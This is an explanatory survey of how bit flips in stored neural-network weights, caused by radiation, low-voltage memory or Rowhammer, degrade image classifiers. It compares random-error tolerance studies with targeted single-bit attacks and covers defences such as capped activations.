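# Targeted bit-flip attacks and tolerance of random bit errors in neural networks

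## How a network's weights are stored and what a flipped bit does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer stores these weights in memory as bits. Sometimes a stored 0 changes to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, although no program wrote anything there. This is called a bit flip. Flips in a network's weights may have no noticeable effect or may wreck the network, depending largely on where they occur.

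Chip designers can save energy by running memory at a lower voltage, but this causes some errors, so they want to know how many errors a network can tolerate. They study random bit errors, which are flips that occur without regard to their effect on the network, and they have often found networks surprisingly tolerant of them. Security researchers study targeted flips, which an attacker causes at positions chosen for their effect. They have found that a handful of these flips, sometimes a single one, can be enough to make a network useless, even one that tolerates many random errors.

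### Weights, loss and accuracy

Many of the experiments use networks that classify images. The image enters as a list of numbers and passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, usually adds a number called a bias to each output, and applies a simple non-linear function, very often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Memory faults can corrupt biases as well as weights. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

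Training sets the weights using labelled examples and a loss, a number that gets smaller as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its gradient until the loss stops improving, and after that the weights stay fixed. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same gradient and use it to find changes that raise the loss. An attacker with that knowledge is usually called white-box.

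Test accuracy is the share of examples outside the training set that the network labels correctly, and test error is the share it labels incorrectly. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so a ten-class network with 90% test error does no better than guessing.

### From weights to bits

Take the integers first, since they are easier. An 8-bit integer in two's complement, the usual way for computers to write signed whole numbers, consists of bits b₇ down to b₀ and has the value

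−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀.

In 8-bit two's complement, the number 85 is 01010101, because 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. Flipping the top bit gives 11010101, which is 85 − 128 = −43. Flipping the lowest bit instead gives 84. The top bit is the most significant bit, meaning that flipping it changes the integer the most, and it also determines the sign. The table below shows the result of flipping each bit of 85. The last column gives the weight that each integer represents if the largest weight in its layer is 0.5, in which case 85 represents 0.335.

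| Bit flipped | Integer after the flip | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| b₇ (sign) | −43 | −0.169 |
| b₆ | 21 | 0.083 |
| b₅ | 117 | 0.461 |
| b₄ | 69 | 0.272 |
| b₃ | 93 | 0.366 |
| b₂ | 81 | 0.319 |
| b₁ | 87 | 0.343 |
| b₀ | 84 | 0.331 |

Networks normally come out of training with 32-bit floating-point weights, though, and those behave very differently when a bit flips. The format is a kind of scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (the power of two), and 23 bits give the fraction, or mantissa. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 124, or 01111100. Flipping the top one gives 11111100, which is 252, and 252 − 127 = 125. The weight is now 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, about 5 × 10³⁷. Flipping the lowest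 bit of the fraction instead would change the original weight by 2⁻²⁶, about 0.000000015.

Like 0.15625, any ordinary weight smaller than 1 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. (If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip produces infinity or an invalid number.) Most trained weights are small, so nearly every weight in a floating-point network has one bit that can enlarge it this much. Flipping the other exponent bits has milder effects. Changing the second-highest exponent bit of 0.15625 from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight to about 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero, and networks can usually tolerate losing a weight.

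Quantization is the conversion of these floating-point weights into small integers, usually of 8 or 4 bits, and a quantized network is one that stores its weights in this way. The purpose is to save memory and energy. The chip in Tesla's driving computer, for instance, holds all its network weights as 8-bit integers. The standard recipe, as Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) give it in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, starts from the largest absolute weight in a layer, q_max, and the number of bits, m. The step size is

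Δ = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1),

which for 8 bits is q_max / 127. The integer in memory is the weight divided by Δ, made whole, and when the network runs, the hardware or software multiplies the integer by Δ again to recover approximately the original weight.

The step size Δ limits how far one flip can move a weight. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by Δ, and flipping the top bit moves it by 128Δ, slightly more than q_max. One flip can therefore shift a weight by at most roughly the size of the layer's largest weight, whereas a flip in a floating-point weight can multiply it by a 39-digit number. With 4 bits the maximum shift is about the same, 8Δ or 8/7 of q_max, but even the lowest bit moves the weight by a seventh of q_max. Averaged over all bit positions, a flip moves an 8-bit weight by about a quarter of q_max and a 4-bit weight by just over half.

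The cap on how much one flip can change a weight doesn't cover flips in the step size, which is itself a real number stored in memory. The cap also doesn't limit the damage to the network. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and eight 4-bit weights. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons give 0 and 1, and the output scores are 0 and −0.143, so the network picks the first class. One output weight is stored as the integer −1, written 1111. Flipping its sign bit gives 0111, which is 7. The weight rises from −0.143 to 1, the scores become 0 and 1, and the network picks the second class.

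The eight weights contain 32 bits in total. Only two of these bits change the prediction for that same input when flipped individually, and both are sign bits in the output layer. Some of the other flips have no effect at all because they alter weights that multiply a hidden neuron whose value is zero. A single random flip would change the prediction about one time in sixteen, while an attacker who had calculated the effect of each flip would change it every time.

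### What flips bits in memory

Radiation is the classic cause of random bit flips. Neutrons from cosmic rays, and to a lesser extent particles from impurities in the chip's packaging, knock loose enough charge to change a stored bit without harming the hardware. Faulty or worn cells also cause errors by sticking at one value or losing their charge too early. Measured error rates published between 2007 and 2009 ranged from roughly one per gigabyte per hour to one per gigabyte per millennium. A network with 93.5 million weight bits, or about 11.7 million 8-bit weights, would have a flip every four or five days at the high end of that range and one every 120,000 years at the low end. If a machine reloads the weights now and then, they will hardly ever contain more than one such flip.

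Low voltage causes far more bit errors. SRAM is the fast memory on the processor chip, and accelerators (chips specialised for running networks) use it to hold weights during computation. Its power consumption grows with the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the voltage saves energy. Below a certain point, though, cells begin to fail. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from 32 SRAM arrays in which the share of failing bits rises exponentially as the voltage falls. A network that tolerated errors in 1% of its bits would allow the SRAM to use roughly 30% less energy. The failures come from small manufacturing differences between cells. A cell that fails at one voltage will generally fail at every lower one too, but the pattern of bad cells differs from chip to chip, so whoever trains the network cannot know it in advance. Researchers therefore treat the errors as random, although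 this is an approximation because on some chips the bad cells line up along columns. An attacker who gains control of the voltage can deliberately increase the number of errors, but that alone doesn't let them choose which bits flip.

Rowhammer is a fault of DRAM, the computer's main memory. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor and arranges the capacitors in rows. To read data, the memory controller opens a whole row and then closes it. The charge leaks away, so the controller also refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening and closing a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it, and if this happens often enough between two refreshes, some cells in those rows change their value even though no program has accessed them. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the tests that made the effect widely known in 2014. The tests found it in 110 of 129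 memory modules from 2008 to 2014, including every module from 2012 and 2013, and in the most sensitive cases about 139,000 openings of one row were enough to cause it. Refreshing every 8 milliseconds or faster removed the errors but slowed the memory and used more power. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains that the problem grows as manufacturers shrink memory, because the cells become smaller and closer together.

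Unlike a cosmic ray, Rowhammer tends to flip the same bits each time. In ten runs of the same test, Kim and colleagues found that more than 70% of the cells that failed did so every time, and *Retrospective* (2023), which looks back at that work, describes the flips as something one can induce predictably. The flips recur because they depend on how each cell is built and what lies beside it. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports that in tests on newer (DDR4) modules, the flips formed a regular pattern along the row, repeating every 64 or 512 bits, that matches the physical layout. Each cell has a row on either side. The control wire of one row shares a strip of silicon with the cell, while the control wire of the other only passes by. Repeatedly opening the row that shares the silicon pushes electrons into the cell and turns a 1 into a 0, while repeatedly opening the passing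 row pulls electrons out and turns a 0 into a 1. This amends the 2014 result that a given cell can flip in only one direction.

Flips don't repeat perfectly. In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) measured the same rows up to 100,000 times each and found that the number of openings a row withstands before its first flip changes unpredictably, in the worst case by a factor of 3.5. An attacker can still plan around a weak cell, but only if the bit they want to change is already stored in one or they can move it there, which is a severe restriction in real memory.

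Error-correcting (ECC) memory adds check bits to each word of data, usually 8 for every 64 bits. The memory controller computes the check bits when it writes the word and again when it reads it. If the two sets differ, the controller can use the difference to correct one wrong bit or detect two.

Simple error-correcting code (ECC) works well against radiation, because two independent hits on one word are very unlikely. It is poorly suited to low-voltage SRAM. Stutz and colleagues calculate that if each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors. Rowhammer flips can also cluster. Kim and colleagues saw up to four in one cache line, the block of memory that a processor fetches at once, and concluded that simple ECC cannot prevent all Rowhammer errors.

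### Average damage and worst damage

The average damage from random bit flips depends on the bit error rate p, the probability that any given stored bit flips. To measure this damage, an experimenter flips each weight bit independently with probability p, runs the damaged network on the test set, and repeats this with new random patterns of flips. Stutz and colleagues call the test error after the flips the robust error, and its average over the patterns measures the damage at each p.

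If v is the string of weight bits and v′ a damaged copy, the average damage is the expected error of v′ when each bit flips with probability p. The worst damage is the highest error of any v′ that differs from v in at most k bits, where k is the attacker's flip budget. For their own attack, Stutz and colleagues also allow at most one flip per weight, mainly for convenience, and assume a white-box attacker who can choose which bits to flip. They acknowledge that this attacker is somewhat stronger than a real Rowhammer attacker, but think it is better to overestimate the attacker when testing a defence.

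The expected number of flips k is p times the number of weight bits. For the network with 93.5 million weight bits, p = 1% means about 935,000 flips, and the count varies little between random patterns (the standard deviation is under 1,000). About 117,000 of those flips, an eighth of the total, hit sign bits. The 320 flips that Stutz and colleagues allow their attacker correspond to p = 0.00034%, and a single flip corresponds to a p of about one in a hundred million.

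These conversions match only the number of flips. Hong and colleagues point out that earlier tests of random changes measured a network's expected performance, while an attacker wants to do the most damage with the fewest changes.

Random tests give limited information about the worst case. If the network had a hundred bits that could each ruin it alone, a random pattern at p = 1% would miss all of them only 37% of the time, so the problem would show up within a few trials. If ruin instead required five particular flips together, a random pattern at the same rate would contain all five with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. No realistic number of random trials would produce that combination, but an attacker with k = 5 needs to find it only once.

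Average damage is also easier to measure than worst-case damage. Sampling can estimate the average to any desired precision, but finding the exact worst case would require trying every combination of flips, and the example network has more than four quadrillion ways to flip just two bits. Attack algorithms therefore search for damaging flips, usually with the help of gradients. The damage they find is only a lower bound on the worst case, so a network that withstands one attack may still fail under a stronger one. For small networks, proof is sometimes possible. The method of Zhang and colleagues can prove that no flip within a small limit, by default one weight, changes the prediction anywhere in a given range of inputs. They tested it on networks with between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons.

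## Before 2019: evidence that networks tolerate random errors

### Fault tolerance and pruning

In the 1980s and early 1990s, many researchers expected neural networks to tolerate damage because brains can lose cells without suddenly losing an ability. A network likewise spreads what it has learned over many connections, so losing one should have little effect. A gradual fall in performance as damage builds up is usually called graceful degradation. Some experiments supported the idea. In *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons* (1993), Kerlirzin and Vallet removed individual neurons and weights and saw accuracy decline gradually.

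Other researchers doubted that networks would tolerate faults without being designed to. In the early 1990s the US Air Force funded research that measured how networks respond to failed neurons, failed connections and small drifts in many weights at once, and that modified the training algorithm to make networks sturdier. In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, Phatak and Koren (1995) distinguished two properties. A network has complete fault tolerance if no single fault can make it fail, and partial fault tolerance if it survives most single faults. Unmodified networks had good partial tolerance, but complete tolerance required at least threefold redundancy. Phatak and Koren also found that testing a small random sample of connections estimated partial tolerance nearly as well as testing all of them. Sampling can't establish complete tolerance, because a connection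 whose failure would make the network fail may be outside the sample. By 2001 some researchers were arguing that neural networks should not be considered intrinsically fault tolerant.

Pruning, the deliberate removal of weights, pointed the other way. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), estimated how much the loss would rise if they set a single weight w to zero. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so they used the curvature h, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight:

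rise in loss ≈ ½ · h · w².

Researchers estimated how much each weight mattered to a network, deleted the weights with the lowest estimates, retrained the network and repeated the process. More than half of the weights in a network for reading handwritten digits were unnecessary. Pruning later became a standard way to make networks smaller and faster. According to Hong and colleagues, this resilience and evidence that networks tolerate slight noise in their weights led to a belief that attackers would find it hard to do serious damage by corrupting weights. Some researchers proposed adding noise to the weights as a defence against manipulated inputs.

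Pruning, however, is weak evidence that networks tolerate memory faults. People who prune a network remove the weights that matter least and usually retrain the rest, while a memory fault can hit any weight and nobody retrains the network afterwards. Pruning also sets weights to zero, whereas a flipped bit can make a weight much larger.

### Random errors in stored weights

Qin, Sun and Vucinic tested bit errors directly in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017). They worked at Western Digital, which makes storage devices, and wanted to know whether such devices could hold a network's weights without error-correcting codes. These codes require 10% to 20% more storage and slow down loading.

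The researchers ruled out floating-point weights because a flip in the top exponent bit can make a weight enormous. They divided the range between the smallest and largest weights into equal steps and stored each weight as a 16-bit step number, so one flip can move a weight by at most half that range. They flipped every bit, including the top one, with the same probability p, and averaged the accuracy of 40 damaged copies of the network at each p. They measured tolerance as the highest p at which this average stayed at or above 95% of the undamaged network's accuracy.

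The tolerated p depended heavily on the network. A small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, tolerated 1.2%. A larger network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, tolerated 0.002%. A network similar to VGG-16, a large image classifier, tolerated 0.0001% when telling cats from dogs. Accuracy varied much more between damaged copies as p increased.

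Qin and colleagues then used one of the 16 bits in each weight as a check bit, which reveals any odd number of flips in that weight. When the check failed, they set the weight to zero. This pruning does little harm because most trained weights are already close to zero. Tolerance rose to 2.1% on MNIST, 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.025% for cats and dogs.

Hong and colleagues later summarised the CIFAR-10 result as an accuracy loss of at most 5% when random errors corrupt 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters. This seems to overstate the tolerance of an unprotected network. The layers that Qin and colleagues list add up to about 2.8 million parameters, or 45 million bits, so a rate of 0.002% means about 900 bit flips. The ratio of 2,600 to 2.5 million is about 0.1%, so the summary may be based on the rate that the network reached with the check bit, although that rate is a share of bits, not parameters.

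### Saving energy with unreliable memory

Chip designers wanted to exploit this tolerance to run SRAM at lower voltages, which saves energy but causes more bit errors. In *Minerva*, Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues (2016) simulated 40-nanometre SRAM and found that running it at 0.7 volts would roughly halve its power use, with a seemingly negligible error rate. They warned that temperature, ageing, voltage noise and manufacturing differences make the real rate far higher, so a design that runs at such voltages has to cope with errors.

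Their main test network had 334,000 8-bit weights and misclassified 1.4% of MNIST digits. They allowed the error to rise by at most 0.14 percentage points, about as much as it varies between training runs with different random initial weights. Without protection, the network exceeded this limit at a p below 0.01%. Above 0.1%, its error was 90%, equivalent to random guessing.

With protection, the same network tolerated failures in 4.4% of its memory cells. The protection circuits sample each bit twice and flag it if the two readings suggest a fault, and the chip replaces every flagged bit with the weight's sign bit. Suppose a cell holding part of the number 85 (01010101) wrongly returns a 1 in the third position from the left, so the weight reads as 117. The sign bit is 0, so the replacement restores 85. If the fault instead turns a 1 into a 0, the replacement leaves the weight too small,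 which is usually harmless. Setting the whole weight to zero also helped, but the network tolerated 44 times as many faults when the chip replaced only the flagged bits.

This let Reagen and colleagues lower the SRAM voltage by more than 200 millivolts, which cut the accelerator's power by a further factor of 2.7 on average across five datasets. With their other optimisations, the total reduction was a factor of 8.1. The method works for any pattern of faults and doesn't require retraining. The 4.4% figure depends on the repair circuits, since the network alone tolerated less than a four-hundredth of that.

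*MATIC* (2018) trained the network to work around the errors of the memory that would hold it. On a low-power 65-nanometre chip, this allowed the voltage to be lowered by up to 60 to 80 millivolts. The method could either cut total energy by a factor of 3.3 compared with the nominal voltage or reduce errors in the network's output by a factor of 18.6. Some of the memory cells that held weights also gave early warning of changes in temperature or voltage. In *EDEN* (2019), Koppula and colleagues applied a similar idea to DRAM, training on measured errors and choosing where in memory to put each weight.

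*MATIC* and *EDEN* both needed the error pattern of a particular memory. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* that this requires measuring the pattern for every chip, memory array and voltage, which makes the training expensive. They also showed that networks trained on one pattern did not cope with other patterns or voltages, and they addressed this by training on random errors instead. *MATIC* and *EDEN* showed that a network can learn to avoid known faults, which is a narrower result than tolerance of random bit errors in general.

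### How much networks tolerated

In the broadest comparison of this period, *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) injected random bit flips into six networks for recognising images or speech. They checked one of their simulations against a real chip, and the measured error differed from the simulated error by 12% on average. Each network kept its accuracy up to some bit error rate and lost it rapidly beyond a higher one. Within a single network, one group of layers could tolerate up to 2,781 times the bit error rate that another could.

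Error tolerance also depended on the storage format. The comparison used a 16-bit format for all weights that covers values from −4 to 4, a wider range than five of the six networks needed. One of the MNIST networks became ten times more tolerant in a format that covers only −2 to 2, because a flip in the top bit then moves a weight half as far.

The table compares results for unprotected networks. The last column is the expected number of flips, calculated from the size of each network.

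| Source | Network | Accuracy loss allowed | Errors tolerated per million bits | Flips at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | MNIST, 16-bit | 5% of the original accuracy | 12,000 | about 63,000 |
| Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 16-bit | 5% of the original accuracy | 20 | about 900 |
| Reagen and colleagues, 2016 | MNIST, 8-bit | 0.14 percentage points | under 100 | under 270 |
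| Reagen and colleagues, 2018 | MNIST, 16-bit | none | 6 | about 60 |
| Reagen and colleagues, 2018 | VGG16, 16-bit | none | 0.004 | about 9 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since a study that allows a 5% loss of accuracy will report far more tolerance than one that allows none. Even so, a claim that networks tolerate random errors needs to state how many. VGG16, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, has about 2.2 billion weight bits, and its accuracy began to fall at around nine random flips, though the decline was gradual at first.

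### A chosen change to one bias

All of these studies changed bits at random. In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) instead chose changes that would make a network misclassify a given input, and they showed that changing a single bias could be enough.

The last layer shows why, because the network adds each bias there directly to the score of one class. If a picture scores 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", raising the dog bias by 6 makes the network answer "dog", no matter how many weights it has. The same happens to every other picture for which "dog" was less than 6 points behind the winner, so a large enough change to one bias can push many inputs into one class.

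Liu and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and simulated the faults in software, so they did not show that anyone could make such changes in real memory. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) reports that the 2017 attack lowered accuracy by 3.86% on MNIST and 2.35% on CIFAR images. It proposes a competing method that keeps the number and size of the changes small and forces several chosen misclassifications with no loss of overall accuracy. Both attacks targeted particular inputs and tried not to affect others, so they left open whether a few chosen changes could ruin a whole network.

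The tolerance studies could not settle that either, because they reported averages over random draws. Qin and colleagues used 40 damaged copies for each bit error rate, the *Minerva* experiments used 500 samples, and the *Ares* experiments used 100 or 150 where the number is known. An average can hide large differences between draws. When Reagen and colleagues damaged a small MNIST network 100 times at p = 0.1%, the mean error was 12.2% but the median was only 6.8%, so a minority of the patterns caused much of the error. They traced this to outliers in which the network kept getting one class wrong, or about half of the classes. Such outliers are a nuisance to a chip designer because they distort the average, but an attacker would want to know which bits caused them.

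Random draws also flip very few of the bits in a large network. At the error rate that VGG16 tolerated, 100 draws would flip fewer than 900 of its 2.2 billion weight bits. If 1,000 of those bits could each ruin the network when flipped alone, the chance that the 100 draws would flip any of them is about 1 in 2,500.

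## 2019: single flips that ruin floating-point networks

In their smaller networks, Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of every weight rather than a random sample, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. Their networks used ordinary 32-bit floating-point weights, the format that Qin and colleagues had ruled out because of its exponent bits.

### Flipping every bit

The 19 networks were all image classifiers: eight for MNIST, six for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Hong and colleagues measured the damage from a flip as a relative drop in accuracy:

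relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

A flip counted as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 10% in relative terms, so a network that started at 95.7% had to fall below about 86%. A weight (biases included) counted as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits was harmful.

Only the eight MNIST networks, which have between 21,840 and 85,670 weights, were small enough for a complete test. The same test on VGG16, with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Hong and colleagues flipped only the exponent bits and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images. For the ImageNet networks, they also drew 20,000 weights at random, flipped only the top exponent bit of each, and averaged the results over five draws. Testing one bit per weight can miss harmful flips in other bits, so the ImageNet figures are probably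 slightly low.

In the MNIST networks, 45% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable, except in one network, where 99% were. The range was 41% to 47% for CIFAR-10 and 41% to 49% for ImageNet. Many of the flips did far more damage than the 10% threshold requires. In LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network, 40% of the weights had a bit whose flip removed more than half of the accuracy. In three of the ImageNet networks, raising the threshold from 10% to 80% hardly changed the number of vulnerable weights.

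According to the paper's introduction, all 19 networks had a flip that removed over 90% of their accuracy, but the abstract says most. "Most" seems more likely, because a CIFAR-10 network that gives the same answer for every picture still gets 10% of them right, so a network that started at 84% loses only 88% of its accuracy.

### Why about half of the weights are vulnerable

Hong and colleagues counted harmful flips in five networks. The counts ranged from 11,019 to 1,185,964, and every harmful flip changed a 0 to a 1.

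In the floating-point format, the damage from a flip depends on which bit changes and in which direction. Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks such a weight toward zero, so it changes by less than 1, and flipping the sign bit changes it by less than 2. Networks usually tolerate changes of that size. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1, however, multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

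Flipping the other exponent bits does much less damage. For any weight between about 0.00003 and 2 in magnitude, the three bits after the top one are already 1, so flipping one of them can only shrink the weight. In the last four bits, a change from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 256, 16, 4 or 2, depending on the bit. *CRAFT* (2023), which deals with faulty memory cells, identifies the second 0 in the exponent as another dangerous position. In 96% of the weights of AlexNet and VGG16, this is the bit that multiplies the weight by 256, but those weights are all smaller than 1/128, so they stay below 2 even after the flip. The counts from the smallest MNIST network are also consistent with the other bits doing little damage. It had 10,972 vulnerable weights and 11,019 harmful bits, so nearly every vulnerable weight had exactly one harmful bit.

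The effect of a flip depends on the weight's original value as well as the bit's position. A weight of 2 or more already has a 1 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit shrinks the weight. *TreeFI* (2026) reports that flipping the same bit in different numbers that a small image network computes as it runs had very different effects on accuracy.

Nearly every weight has a bit that can enlarge it this much, but only the positive weights, about half of the total, are vulnerable. If a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the neuron's output is also enormous whenever the input to that weight is positive. That output swamps everything else the next layer adds up, so the network's answer depends on this one neuron. If the weight is negative, the same input makes the sum hugely negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. The network then loses one neuron for that picture, which it can usually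 tolerate.

Hong and colleagues checked this by replacing ReLU with PReLU, a variant that lets negative numbers through after scaling them. The share of vulnerable weights in the same small MNIST design rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

In LeNet-5, negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers. No ReLU follows the last layer, so an enormous negative weight there can stop the network from ever choosing one of the ten classes. This lowers accuracy by about a tenth, which is right at the threshold. Hong and colleagues suggest that changing a first-layer weight has much the same effect as corrupting the image.

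Other changes to the networks made little difference. Doubling the width of the layers left the vulnerable share at 50% on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10, so the wider networks had more vulnerable weights. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, tend to keep weights small, but they lowered the vulnerable share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Small weights don't help much because one flip can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵.

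### How often a random flip does damage

In VGG16, 42.1% of the weights were vulnerable. If each of these has one harmful bit among its 32, the chance that a single random flip does damage is

42.1% / 32 ≈ 1.3%,

or about one in 76. Hong and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because it counts only the top exponent bit. For the networks where they counted harmful bits directly, dividing by the total number of bits gives similar results.

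| Network | Dataset | Vulnerable weights | Chance that a random flip is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with ReLU | MNIST | 50.2% | 1.6% (1 in 63) |
| Same network with PReLU | MNIST | 99.2% | 3.1% (1 in 32) |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 46.8% | 1.5% (1 in 68) |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 47.3% | 1.5% (1 in 68) |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 42.1% | 1.3% (1 in 76) |

Floating-point networks don't tolerate many random errors either. At a 1.3% chance of harm per flip, 53 random flips are more likely than not to include a harmful one, and 350 flips will include one 99% of the time. VGG16 has 4.4 billion weight bits, so 53 flips are a bit error rate of only about one in 80 million.

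The number format explains much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier tolerance results. The CIFAR-10 network of Qin and colleagues kept 95% of its accuracy after about 900 random flips because its 16-bit format confined every weight to a fixed range. Hong and colleagues found that a random flip in the floating-point weights of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 had a 1.5% chance of being harmful. If Qin's network had the same rate, 900 flips would include about 13 harmful ones, and the chance of including none would be below one in 600,000.

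Even among floating-point formats, the damage a flip can do depends on the size of the exponent. The 16-bit format has five exponent bits, and its largest finite value is 65,504. Qin and colleagues give the example of a weight of 0.33 that becomes 21,840 when its top exponent bit flips. A weight that large still ruins many networks, but it is far smaller than the 10³⁷ or so that a flip can produce in the 32-bit format. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024), AlexNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet were more resilient overall in the 16-bit format than in the 32-bit one when one bit in a thousand flipped.

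Hardware researchers had found the same problem slightly earlier. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments, from 2017, that flipped single bits in a simulated accelerator as it classified an image. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1.62% of the flips changed the answer of one ImageNet network, compared with 0.28% for 16-bit. For AlexNet the figures were 0.38% and 0.32%. A 32-bit format with 21 bits for range and 10 for precision had 260 times the failure rate of one with 5 bits for range and 26 for precision.

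Unlike flips in stored weights, each of these faults affects a single image and then disappears. Li and colleagues call the networks "naturally highly resilient" because only a small fraction of faults reach the output, but they also say that their work overturned the belief that networks are largely resilient. Both descriptions are reasonable. A 1% chance of failure per flip is small if a cosmic ray flips a bit once a week, although it was still too high for the car safety standards they had in mind. It is far too high for a chip that runs its memory at a voltage where thousands of bits fail.

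A random bit flip in a floating-point VGG16 succeeds 1.3% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the weights but can flip the top exponent bit of one of them succeeds 42.1% of the time, and one who also knows the weights can succeed every time.

### Simulated Rowhammer attackers

Hong and colleagues then simulated attackers who use Rowhammer. They first tried the steps on physical machines but decided that results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise, so they used a published database of flips in 12 DRAM setups.

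The "surgical" attacker can make a flip land on a chosen weight, but must first find a memory cell that will flip in a suitable position. This search took 4 attempts with the best memory, 4,679 with the worst, and 64 at the median. At 200 milliseconds per attempt, the worst case takes about 16 minutes. The figures were identical for all five ImageNet networks because vulnerable weights were so plentiful that only the memory affected the search. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker can bring a chosen weight and a weak cell together.

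The "blind" attacker has no control over where flips land, so this is close to a test of random errors, and VGG16 did badly. Hong and colleagues ran 25 simulations for each of the 12 setups, with at most 300 attempts in each. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs reduced accuracy by more than 10%. With the most susceptible memory, 24 runs did so, compared with 1 for the memory with the fewest 0-to-1 flips. In that one run, a single flip removed 99.9% of the accuracy. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, since the weights take up most of its memory. The simulation assumed that flips hit only the memory of the program running the network, whereas a real blind attacker might disturb other parts of the machine.

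A single flip can also do less noticeable damage. Hong and colleagues looked for flips that make a network misclassify a particular image as a chosen class while lowering overall accuracy by less than 5%. In the small MNIST network, they found 141 weights where a flip could make the network read a given 4 as a 6. They also examined networks that reuse the early layers of a public network, as developers often do to save training time. Every vulnerable weight in the reused layers was also vulnerable in the public network, so an attacker could find it without seeing the final network.

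### Random testing against guided search

Knowing that 1.3% of flips are harmful isn't enough to identify them. In *BinFI*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) measured how well random testing finds individual harmful bits. They flipped bits in the numbers that a network computes as it runs, not in its stored weights, and called a bit critical if flipping it changed the network's answer for a given input. For two networks that steer cars, a changed answer meant that the steering angle moved by more than a set amount.

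Their method uses the fact that a larger error in one of these numbers usually causes a larger error in the output. For each number, the program first flips the middle one of the 0s. If the answer changes, the program treats every higher 0 as critical too and searches the lower ones. If the answer stays the same, it searches the higher ones. It then does the same for the 1s. With 32-bit numbers, this takes about a fifth as many trials as flipping every bit.

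In the four networks meant for driving, this search found about 99.6% of the critical bits. Random testing found about 19% with the same number of trials, and only about 63% with as many trials as there were bits, because some trials repeat bits already tested. With N random draws from N bits, the chance of missing any particular bit is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%.

Random testing did estimate the share of critical bits accurately, though. With a twentieth of the trials needed for a complete test, its estimate was within one percentage point in 11 of 12 cases. Chen and colleagues recommend it when only the overall rate is needed. The earlier tolerance studies measured this kind of rate, so their use of random draws was reasonable.

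The gap between 19% and 99.6% overstates how much a guided search helps an attacker, who needs only one harmful bit. Trying random flips on a private copy of a floating-point VGG16 would find one after about 76 attempts. A guided search helps much more in networks where harmful bits are rare.

### Bounded activations and low-precision weights

Since the damage comes from enormous values spreading through the network, one remedy is to cap them. ReLU6 works like ReLU but also replaces anything above 6 with 6. Hong and colleagues trained their small MNIST network with ReLU6, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 50.2% to 1.4% with no real loss of accuracy. For the ImageNet networks, they swapped in ReLU6 without retraining. They also tried capping each layer at the largest value it normally produces.

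| Network | Cap on activations | Accuracy without flips | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | each layer's normal maximum | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | none | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | each layer's normal maximum | 64.3% | 12.1% |

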